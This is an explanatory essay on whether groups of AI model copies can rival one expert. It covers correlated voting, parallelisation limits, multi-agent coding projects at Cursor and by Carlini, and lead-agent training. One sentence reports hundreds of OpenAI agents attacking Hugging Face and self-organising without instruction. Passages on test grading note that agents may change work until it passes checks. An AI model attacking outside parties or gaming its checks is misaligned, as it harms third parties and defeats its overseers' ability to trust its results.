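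That is a good answer about cost, but it means copies are no longer the scarce resource. If a researcher spends half the time writing code and half waiting for experiments, writing code ten times as fast increases total output by only about 80%. The first participant thought people would reorganise their work to wait less. A sceptic in the same exchange replied that the slowest part would still be the judgment of the senior researchers who choose which ideas to pursue. The sceptic expected such AI to double their output at best.

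The first participant had compared the copies to fast, cheap junior employees, but later clarified that each of the 50 would need to be about as good as an AI company's median engineering hire, or a bit better. The number 50 came from how many copies one salary might buy, and nobody in the exchange had measured whether that many would match one researcher.

Chan and colleagues apply Epoch AI's token-counting method to a much larger workforce of researchers. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by 500,000, the average number that models wrote in AI research tests lasting up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction.

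These estimates rest on different assumptions. Only the repeated-attempts formula gives the number of instances needed to close a given gap in skill. The others give the number of copies that a given supply of chips or money could run.

| Estimate | Number of copies | Skill of each copy | Independence and checking | How the work divides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 8 | Succeeds 20% of the time | Fully independent attempts, perfect checker | No need to divide it | Left out |
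| Karnofsky | Several hundred million | Human level | Copies coordinate; checking left out | Like the work of a huge human workforce | The computation used for training |
| *How large of an army could you make* | About 1 million, at 100 times human speed | Human level | Left out | High speed helps with work that must happen in order | The computation used for training |
| Finnveden | About 500,000 | Can be below expert level | The group can evaluate many solutions | Into small subtasks | The chips used for training |
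| The 50-copy exchange | 50 | A competent engineer | A manager directs them; checking left out | Enough separate tasks for 50 | $400,000 a year, plus experiments |
| Chan and colleagues | 2 million to 200 million | Expert level | Copies may duplicate work | Some research is hard to run in parallel | Similar to running today's models |

### Returns to a larger research workforce

Economists have a separate way to ask what additional researchers contribute. They compare the growth of a field's workforce with the field's progress and fit a rule to the result. Chan and colleagues use the equation

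dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ measures the returns to having more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is lower, it less than doubles it. The exponent β describes whether new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

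Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This λ implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. They focus mostly on the ratio r = λ/β. If AI does all the research and better software expands the AI workforce in proportion, progress speeds up whenever r is above 1. The central estimates of r for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and the 90% range extends below 1 for two of them.

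Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025, using the same ratio, that full automation of AI research could set off this kind of acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives diminishing returns to parallel labour their own parameter, λ, separate from r. A λ below 1 means diminishing returns, the opposite of the average that Chan and colleagues use. The disagreement is striking because Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

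A λ above 1 is questionable even for a whole field. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each area. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list duplicated effort among the things that could slow progress.

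These exponents come from thousands of people in many organisations, working on different questions over several years, not from a group on one machine. When one laboratory publishes a useful method, everybody else can build on it, which could make a growing field more productive per person. Instances working on a single fault get little of that benefit. If λ were 1.40 in Carlini's compiler project, sixteen instances would do the work of 48, but on the Linux kernel they did the work of one.

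The equation also treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. But Chan and colleagues themselves write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

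## The case that copies of a weaker mind do not add up to an expert

Naam argues that the doubt about replacing one genius with many mediocre researchers also applies to AI agents. In his October 2026 essay, he accepts that more agents speed up the work, but finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" assumes that each mind outclasses a Nobel Prize winner. Naam calls this a crucial part of the premise, and he doesn't dispute what copies of a genius could do. Copies that fall short of an expert face three obstacles: they tend to make the same mistakes, some problems are beyond all of them, and some steps can't begin until others have finished.

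### How quickly the returns shrink

Naam ranks the ways in which output can respond to extra input, from the most generous to the least.

| Returns | What it takes to get more |
|---|---|
| Super-linear | Less than twice the input doubles the output |
| Linear | Twice the input doubles the output |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | Four times the input doubles the output |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 32 times the input doubles the output |
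| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times the input doubles the output |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount |
| Sub-logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether |

When the input is the number of instances, the exponent is the parallelisation exponent λ. If n instances do n^λ times the work of one, doubling the work takes 2^(1/λ) times as many instances. The eight-chip server described earlier has room for about 310 instances with moderately long contexts. Together they would do about 18 times the work of one instance at an exponent of 0.5, about three times at 0.2, and less than twice at 0.1.

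Which row applies depends on the task. Carlini's group probably got nearly linear returns on the separate tests, but its exponent on the Linux kernel was about zero, meaning that extra instances added almost nothing.

Naam concludes that the clearest evidence on larger groups suggests logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains on harder problems. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues assume better than linear returns.

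He also cites a figure from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. But experiments need chips as well as ideas, and OpenAI's researchers may have used many of those tokens for other work. The figure is a good reason not to measure output in tokens, but it is weak evidence about groups of instances.

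Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and that the returns could improve if agents get better at dividing up problems. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who republished Naam's essay, finds the argument interesting but isn't sure how much it matters while the models keep improving so fast.

### Why ten copies may count as three

Copies of one model have the same weights and were trained on the same data, so when one misreads a question, the others often do too. Asking ten copies is like polling ten members of one family, which tells a pollster less about how a town will vote than polling ten strangers would.

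Suppose each of n instances has probability p of answering correctly, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of one instance's score, which measures its spread around the average, is p(1 − p). If the instances are independent, the variance of the group's average score is p(1 − p)/n, so a larger group is more reliable.

Now let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two instances. It is 0 if one instance's success tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Each pair of instances now adds a shared part, ρp(1 − p), to the variance of the total, and there are n(n − 1) pairs if we count each one in both directions. The variance of the average becomes

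[np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p)] / n² = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number of voters is the number of independent instances whose average would have this same variance. Setting p(1 − p)/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.3, ten copies count as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent voters. All 310 instances on the server count as 3.3. As the number of copies grows, this count approaches 1/ρ, or about 3.3, and never exceeds it.

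### When a majority helps and when it hurts

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. His jury theorem covers independent voters choosing between two answers to a question. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

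| Voters | Majority correct if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Correlation removes most of the benefit shown in the middle column. With ρ at 0.3, even an unlimited number of copies is equivalent to about 3.3 independent voters, so the majority would be right only about 65% of the time.

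Voting can lower accuracy even when a model is right more often than not. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on six questions out of ten, and 30% of the time on the other four. One instance would average 66%, but a very large group that votes would get the six right and the four wrong, scoring 60%. Expert-level problems are often like those four, because their obvious answer tends to be wrong. If most instances wrongly answer that a second payment retry is harmless, a vote will keep it in the online shop's program.

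One good reply is that when a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half the votes. If three instances out of ten give the correct answer, 42, and the other seven give seven different numbers, 42 wins. This works only when the wrong answers are scattered, and instances that share a misreading will give the same wrong answer.

The stronger reply is that a reliable checker makes a majority unnecessary. If one instance in a hundred finds a valid proof, a proof verifier will accept it even if all the others disagree. In *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. By comparison, a vote among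 copies on whether the hypothesis is true would have been almost useless.

### Thirty copies answering one question

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures how many independent answers a group of copies contains. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope each pull less hard as the team grows.

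Most of the results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Groups of up to thirty instances answered 724 hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Each instance answered alone and then revised its answer twice. The group's answer was the most common one after these revisions.

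In the debate condition, the instances read one another's answers before revising their own. In the self-correction condition, each instance reread its own answer, which the researchers presented as a teammate's. In the noise condition, it read answers to unrelated questions. If debate did no better than self-correction, the benefit would have to come from having another try.

The correlation between instances may change with the size of the group, so Bertalanič and Fortuna modelled it as ρ = c × n^(−β). Putting this into the formula for the effective number of voters gives their two-parameter law:

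n_eff / n = 1 / (1 + c(n − 1)n^(−β))

Here c is the strength of the correlation, and β is how quickly it falls as the group grows. (This β is unrelated to the one in the equation for research progress.) If β is 0, the effective number can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the size of the group only if β is at least 1.

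The table shows the fitted values and the effective number of different answers among thirty copies. That number is 1 if all thirty agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers.

| Questions | Condition | c | β | Effective number among thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| MMLU-Hard | Self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| MMLU-Hard | Noise | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
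| GSM-Hard | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| GSM-Hard | Noise | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.44 |
| GPQA Diamond | Debate | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| GPQA Diamond | Self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| GPQA Diamond | Noise | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.76 |

On the multiple-choice questions, extra copies stop contributing almost at once. The fitted law gives 1.08 effective voters for two debating copies on MMLU-Hard, and never more than 1.18 however many are added. The effective number was higher on GSM-Hard, where thirty copies that didn't debate gave about six effective answers. But much of that variety consisted of different wrong numbers, and doubling the effective number would eventually take about sixteen times as many copies. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether the copies were right or wrong together, β was close to zero in every row, and the ceilings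 were between 1.1 and 1.6.

Debate was no more accurate than self-correction. With thirty copies, their scores were within two percentage points of each other on all three sets of questions. On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose from 10% before revision to 26% with debate and 28% with self-correction, so seeing other instances' answers added nothing to the gain from revision. On GPQA Diamond, thirty copies scored about 31% with either method, compared with 25% for guessing.

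Individual instances did learn from debating. In groups of ten on GSM-Hard, 8.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.5% from right to wrong. But the instances also converged. After debate, all thirty copies agreed on the same wrong answer to 48% of the GPQA questions, compared with 11% in the noise condition, and no voting method can correct a unanimous error. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Holme (2026) similarly objects to the hope that AI agents will become cleverer by socialising, since human groups show collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Understanding AI, which is more hopeful about large groups, also lists groupthink among their risks.

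Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the convergence with a simple model in which each teammate who holds the most common answer has a chance α of persuading an instance that disagrees. If each instance reads k teammates in each of τ rounds, the remaining disagreement is roughly the original amount times (1 − α)^(kτ). Only the product of k and τ matters, so reading four teammates once should have about the same effect as reading one teammate four times. Their test results mostly matched this prediction, though less closely with only one round. Having each instance read fewer teammates therefore slows the convergence, but adding rounds undoes the benefit.

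They recommend three to five self-correcting copies where the model is usually right, and about ten on harder questions. Testing groups of two, three and five was enough to predict results for groups of up to thirty, with an average error of 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### How far the result extends

A low effective number of voters isn't always a failure. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.2% on MMLU-Hard by itself, and five debating copies counted as 1.02 voters. They agreed mainly because they were right, as two copies of a perfect expert would.

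On MMLU-Hard, the copies' answers already had a correlation of about 0.97 in the first round, before any debate. Questions differ in difficulty, so copies tend to get the same easy ones right and the same hard ones wrong. The researchers also used a sampling setting that favours the most likely words, and they note that more random sampling would have produced more variety.

Most of the models were small, the questions had short answers, and the instances had no tools or checkers. Each instance saw at most 120 tokens of a teammate's response, roughly 90 words, which is hardly enough to explain a difficult argument. The results are strong evidence against having copies of a small model discuss exam questions, but weaker evidence about agents that can read files and run tests. Those agents can learn from a failed test that their teammates are wrong.

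Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing models lowers the correlation. In groups with equal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B instances, the fitted ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA Diamond. These are large relative gains, but even the best mixed group was worth fewer than three independent voters.

Giving the instances different prompts or evidence might do more, though the experiment didn't test either. Instances with different evidence still have to combine what they know. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report, describes a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on which flag it is. Researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard found that groups of sixteen agents did best. Smaller groups didn't gather enough evidence, and larger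 ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

### Problems beyond every copy

The repeated-attempts formula gives eight copies an 83% success rate if each copy succeeds 20% of the time. This assumes that the copies have some chance of solving every task.

Suppose instead that the model never solves 30% of the tasks and succeeds 28.6% of the time on each of the rest. Its average is still 20%, because 0.7 × 28.6% = 20%. With a perfect checker, n attempts now solve

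0.7 × (1 − 0.714ⁿ)

of the tasks. Eight copies solve 65%, sixteen solve just under 70%, and a million do no better than 70%. An expert who succeeds 80% of the time would be ahead of any number of copies.

Both models score 20% on a test with one attempt per task, so that test can't distinguish them. The correlation between copies isn't a reliable warning either. It is only about 0.11 in this example, much lower than the 0.3 used earlier, yet almost a third of the tasks are out of reach. Finding the ceiling requires running the model many times on the same tasks to see which ones it never solves.

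Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports on 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier experiments had suggested that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so a model given enough attempts would eventually solve every problem. GPT-5's share grew more slowly than that and appeared to level off below 50%. Adding every other model and run that Epoch AI had on file raised the total only to 57%.

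A smaller test in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows the same overlap. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of the 48 hardest problems. If each run's successes had been spread randomly across the problems, the two runs together would have solved about eleven different ones. They solved eight, because both runs solved the same four. Two runs are a very small sample, and they used different software, but the result is consistent with an AI model that can solve certain problems easily and most of the others almost never.

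It is hard to prove that a model can never solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts on average has a 52% chance of failing in all 32 runs, so some of the unsolved problems may only have needed more copies. But a problem that takes thousands of attempts is practically impossible for a small group on one machine.

Newer models have since solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The ceiling therefore looks temporary, but the result also supports Naam's emphasis on the ability of each mind, because better models made far more difference than further runs of GPT-5.

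### Steps that must follow one another

Some work can't be shared out because each step depends on the result of the last. If s is the share of a job that has to happen in order, n instances that divide the rest perfectly can speed it up by at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much faster a program will run on several processors, also applies to cooperating AI instances. Suppose a repair takes one instance ten hours, and five of those hours go to diagnostic tests that each depend on the previous result. Sixteen instances can cut the other five hours to about 19 minutes, so the job takes 5.3 hours and the group is 1.9 times as fast as one instance. Adding more instances can never make the group more than twice as fast, because the diagnostic tests still take five hours.

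In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this limit applies to groups of instances. They assigned sets of twenty small programming tasks, such as parts of a mathematics library or a data analysis, to groups of one to five instances and told each instance which tasks to do. The sets ranged from the most parallel, in which eighteen tasks were independent, to the most serial, in which sixteen depended on one another.

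Groups gained most on the parallel sets and almost nothing on the serial ones. On the parallel sets, the law limits the speed-up from five instances to about 3.6. Even there, groups running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to fall short of the limit, though groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fall significantly below it. The tasks were small and the researchers had already divided the work, so a real project would probably be harder to divide.

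Amdahl's law assumes that dividing the work creates no extra work. The software engineer Frederick Brooks made a harsher observation about human teams, now known as Brooks's law, that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up their trainers' time, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. Five people who all talk to one another form 10 pairs, sixteen form 120, and fifty form 1,225.

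Instances avoid part of this overhead. A new instance can read a briefing in seconds, and a lead instance that handles all communication needs only one link to each of the others. But every message uses context and processing time.

Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed up the work, but it doesn't guarantee that the expert will stay ahead. If one instance can complete the diagnosis in an hour and an engineer needs five, the instance may finish first without any help. The expert's advantage is greatest when the early steps need good judgment. If the instance making the diagnosis wrongly identifies the shop's database as the cause, the other fifteen will quickly write repairs that the database doesn't need.

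## The case that organisation and training decide the result

Some engineers and researchers think that how a group divides its work and whether its model has learned to cooperate matter more than the number of instances or the skill of each one. For example, fifteen instances that are repairing a healthy database needed someone to check the diagnosis before they acted on it, not more skill or more instances.

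Their best evidence comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin describes how Cursor had an old and a new version of its agent system build the same database program. Both versions used the same models and had the same amount of time, and they differed only in the software and rules that organised the agents. After four hours, the new version's databases answered 73% to 85% of the test queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old version's.

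### How a group divides its work

Instances that share one program have to avoid doing the same job twice and overwriting one another's changes. In Carlini's compiler group, each instance claimed its job with a small file called a task lock. The main copy of the code sat in Git, a program that records and combines changes, and each instance worked on its own copy. If two instances claimed the same job at once, Git forced the second to choose another. When an instance finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the main copy and removed its lock. The surrounding software then started a new session with an empty context, in which the instance read the project's notes and picked its next job. The group had no lead instance and no other channel for messages.

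Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early system at Cursor in which equal agents claimed tasks in a single shared file, controlled by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, which implies a parallelisation exponent λ of about 0.23 to 0.37. Carlini's group of sixteen instances had a separate file for each task, so an instance holding one lock didn't keep the others waiting. This may be why the group did better, though the models were also different.

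Cursor then let every agent read the file freely, and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems, because no agent was responsible for the whole. So Cursor gave the agents separate roles. Planners explore the code and write tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker carries out one task without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the work should continue.

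Lin suspects that this division helps more by keeping contexts short than by letting agents work in parallel. An agent that does a large job alone has to keep the plan, its place in the plan and the details of the current step in one context. Dividing the job keeps the planner's context from filling with code and a worker's from filling with the plan. For the online shop, a worker might read 4,000 lines of payment code and tell the planner the only thing it needs to know, that the code retries a failed payment after 30 seconds.

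Many systems pass summaries upward like this, including Anthropic's research product. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models lead groups, uses a version in which the lead can also choose a different model for each subagent. Epoch AI points out that splitting work among subagents also uses memory more efficiently. If one instance does five separate subtasks in order, its cache still holds the first four when it starts the fifth, whereas five instances would each hold only their own subtask.

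A summary reaches only the lead, so groups also need a shared place, such as a message board or a set of notes, where any instance can record facts for the others to read. Cursor's newer system has a folder called the Field Guide, and the software adds its index to every new agent's context. The agents choose what goes in, within a line limit. The model's weights don't change during a project, so if one agent finds that a test fails for a strange reason and doesn't write it down, the next agent has to rediscover it.

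### Sixteen instances and a compiler

Carlini's project is a good test of how far a group can get with very little organisation. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the sixteen instances read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. If they ran for the full two weeks, they wrote about 116 tokens per second between them, slightly less than the DGX Station writes with two instances of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Writing speed alone would therefore not prevent a single machine from taking on a project of this size. (The instances also had to read a great deal, and Claude Opus 4.6 is a different model that outsiders can't run themselves.)

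The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites and could build several well-known programs, including the game Doom. Carlini gave some instances special roles. One merged duplicate code, another criticised the design, and others worked on speed or documentation.

The group's compiler also had serious defects. PCs with x86 processors start Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that step must fit within 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this step. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it builds run less efficiently than those GCC builds with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but didn't fully succeed.

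Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes him as generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI now automates the writing of code, which makes design and stewardship more important. In this project, Carlini still did much of that work, specifying parts of the design and building the tests.

Organisation seems to explain only part of the result. Carlini has set the same project for every model in the Claude 4 series. The early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Claude Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 compiled Linux. Carlini doesn't say whether the earlier models worked in the same arrangement, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Still, the comparison suggests that reorganising the work let a stalled group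 make progress again, and that a better model raised the limit on what the group could finish.

### A browser and a database

Cursor's first large project, in January 2026, was a web browser. Hundreds of agents ran at once for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin does not say what the browser cost, but says that Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens. The programmer Simon Willison tried the browser and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon near the search button. Lin later wrote that the browser fell far short of polished software.

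Cursor compared its old and new systems on SQLite, a small and very widely used database program. The agents received its 835-page manual but not its source code, its tests or access to the internet. Cursor graded the results on millions of queries with known answers and never told the agents that these queries existed, so they could not keep changing the program until it passed. This makes the grading more convincing than the compiler's, where the instances worked directly from the tests.

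The old system's agents did plenty of work, but most of it was wasted. With xAI's Grok 4.5, the system saved 68,000 changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's rate. It also produced more than 70,000 conflicts, in which agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways, and Cursor stopped the run. Planners that had no information about each other had built the same parts of the program several times. Even when the old system passed all the tests, its programs were much longer than the new system's.

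| Models | Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Conflicts | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Grok 4.5 | Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Grok 4.5 | Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | Lines of code in the finished engine | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | Lines of code in the engine | 19,013 (97% of tests passed) | 4,645 (100% passed) |

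In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves and must make sure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. They record each decision in a shared document, and code that depends on a decision refers to that document. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. If a file grows too large, the software blocks further changes until another agent has split it. Reviewers then check the work. Some see only the finished code, while others see the worker's full record or run on a different model.

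An agent may also break the core of the program on purpose if the core needs to change. It leaves a comment explaining why, and all the code that relied on the old design then fails to compile. Every agent that meets one of these errors finds the comment and updates its own part, so nobody has to send hundreds of messages.

Some of Cursor's lessons about organisation did not last. In January, Lin reported that a separate agent for resolving conflicts had caused more delays than it prevented, and that workers could handle conflicts themselves. By the time of the SQLite project, he considered workers bad at this and had brought in the neutral agent. The amount of work had meanwhile grown from a peak of about 1,000 saved changes per hour to about 1,000 per second, so whether a rule works may depend on the size of the group.

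A setup that works for one model may not suit another. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison, but the model fell into runaway loops under prompts that worked for the others. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it used the older GPT-5.5. A newer model therefore doesn't automatically make a better group, which is the strongest point in this project against judging a group by its model alone.

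The costs suggest that skill matters most in planning. All the new groups eventually passed every test, but their costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. In the most expensive group, GPT-5.5 was both planner and worker, and the workers alone cost $9,373. In the cheapest, Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, did the rest. Those workers cost $411, while the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the total cost but used a small fraction of the tokens. Lin concludes that few moments in a large task need the best available model. This weakens the objection that every member of a group must be an expert, but it doesn't show that weak instances can replace an expert, because a strong model still made the important decisions.

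The project also does not show that a group can beat a person, because nobody asked a programmer, or a team of programmers, to rebuild SQLite from the manual under the same conditions. Cursor sells a product for this kind of work and ran the tests itself. SQLite's source code is public, and the models had probably seen it in training, which would make the job easier than writing a new database. Cursor also ran groups in which Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 did both the planning and the work, but graded those only informally. It published the code from the all-Opus group, and Lin's first impression was that the code looked great.

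Good tests helped both projects. Carlini writes that the checker must be nearly perfect, or the instances will solve the wrong problem. Tests also help divide the work, as the compiler's separate failing tests did. If a shop has one intermittent fault that nobody can reproduce, somebody has to work out what the separate tasks are before a group can share them. Much of an expert's value is in doing that, and neither project compared the instances with an expert at it.

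### Training a model to lead

The instances in these projects cooperated largely because engineers wrote good rules for them. Epoch AI expects training to replace such rules, including those in the prompts for Anthropic's research product, which named the subagents' roles and stated how many to start. Early language models reasoned better when users added "let's think step by step", and developers later trained newer models to do this unprompted. Epoch AI thinks models will learn to organise group work in the same way, because a model that can see the task is better placed to choose the number of subagents than an engineer who wrote the prompt months earlier. It acknowledges that large gains require tasks that split into parts with little shared context, and that nobody knows how many tasks split this way.

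The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model this way soon afterwards and explains the method in detail in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, found no other public industrial system, among those it covered, whose developer had clearly disclosed training the lead model this way.

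The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The lead instance can use tools, create subagents and give them tasks. Training updates only the lead, while the subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. It treats the subagents' reports like any other tool output.

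Moonshot kept the subagents fixed because it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to a group's result. Training all the agents at once on the final answer would reward some bad work when the answer was right and punish some good work when it was wrong. To save computation, Moonshot also began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

The lead's score for each attempt is

reward = a × r_parallel + b × r_finish + r_performance

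The last term measures the quality of the final result. Without the other two, the lead tended to do everything alone, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. But a lead could earn that reward by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights a and b to zero, so only the quality of the result counts by the end of training.

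The lead also has a limited number of steps, and the way Moonshot counts them favours a sensible division of work. It adds up, over all stages of the task,

critical steps = steps by the lead + steps by the slowest subagent in that stage

Suppose the lead takes one step to start four subagents, which need 9, 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the group took 72 in total. Starting ten more subagents on short jobs wouldn't lower the count, but splitting the 40-step job into two jobs of 20 would lower it to 21. The lead therefore has a reason to look for the job that is delaying the stage.

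Moonshot trained the lead agent on tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within the limits, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents. It never told the lead to work in parallel, but the lead did so more as training went on, and its accuracy rose too.

On broad searches, the trained group finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct items it found with the share of its items that were correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of having subagents, and it didn't include a person. Searching many sources is also the kind of task that is easiest to divide. According to the survey, the largest groups Moonshot reports are 100 subagents for K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6, but most jobs may need far fewer.

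### Training instances to work as equals

Kimi's subagents learn only to carry out what the lead agent assigns, not to cooperate with one another. OpenAI has tried a more ambitious approach, according to Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning there. He has said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. By his account, reported in Understanding AI, this was hard because developers had trained earlier reasoning models to work through problems alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, so they tended to keep working by themselves.

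This fits what Bertalanič and Fortuna found when copies debated exam questions. A model trained only on its own has had no training in when to stop for another instance's message or when to keep its own answer. Training could in principle teach both. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face formed teams and divided up the work without being told to.

Brown hasn't said much about what made the training succeed. He attributes it mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful, and he credits the model far more than the group for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. If he is right, the ability to cooperate depends partly on how capable the model is, and a developer could not make instances of a weak model work well together through training alone.

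### Different minds instead of more copies

A group can also be organised around differences between its members. The philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo make the fullest case for this in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one.

Proponents of this view rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each problem solver improves a solution until its own method gets stuck. A solver with a different method may be able to continue from there, so the group stops only where every member is stuck. Ten solvers with the same method all stop at the same place. The argument requires the group to recognise improvements, so a diverse group still needs a good checker.

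Variety can also keep an unpopular idea alive. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept investigating bacteria and eventually showed that they were the cause. A more uniform community might have abandoned the idea. Singer and Garzino Demo add that a group can assign cautious work to some members and speculative work to others, whereas one researcher finds it hard to do both well.

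Developers can make AI agents differ by making the sampling more random, giving the agents different perspectives through their prompts, or using models with different designs and training data. Only the last changes the information available to the agents. If a model's training data left out a fact about a chemical reaction, an instance told to criticise another instance's answer will usually lack that fact too.

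Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also think that intelligence is social, but their evidence complicates the case for separate instances. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 already produce something like a debate between several perspectives while working alone, and that strengthening this debate made the models more accurate. One instance may therefore get part of the benefit of a group. Singer and Garzino Demo would answer that all these perspectives share the same gaps. Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests of mixed groups partly support that view, although even the best group was worth fewer than three independent voters.

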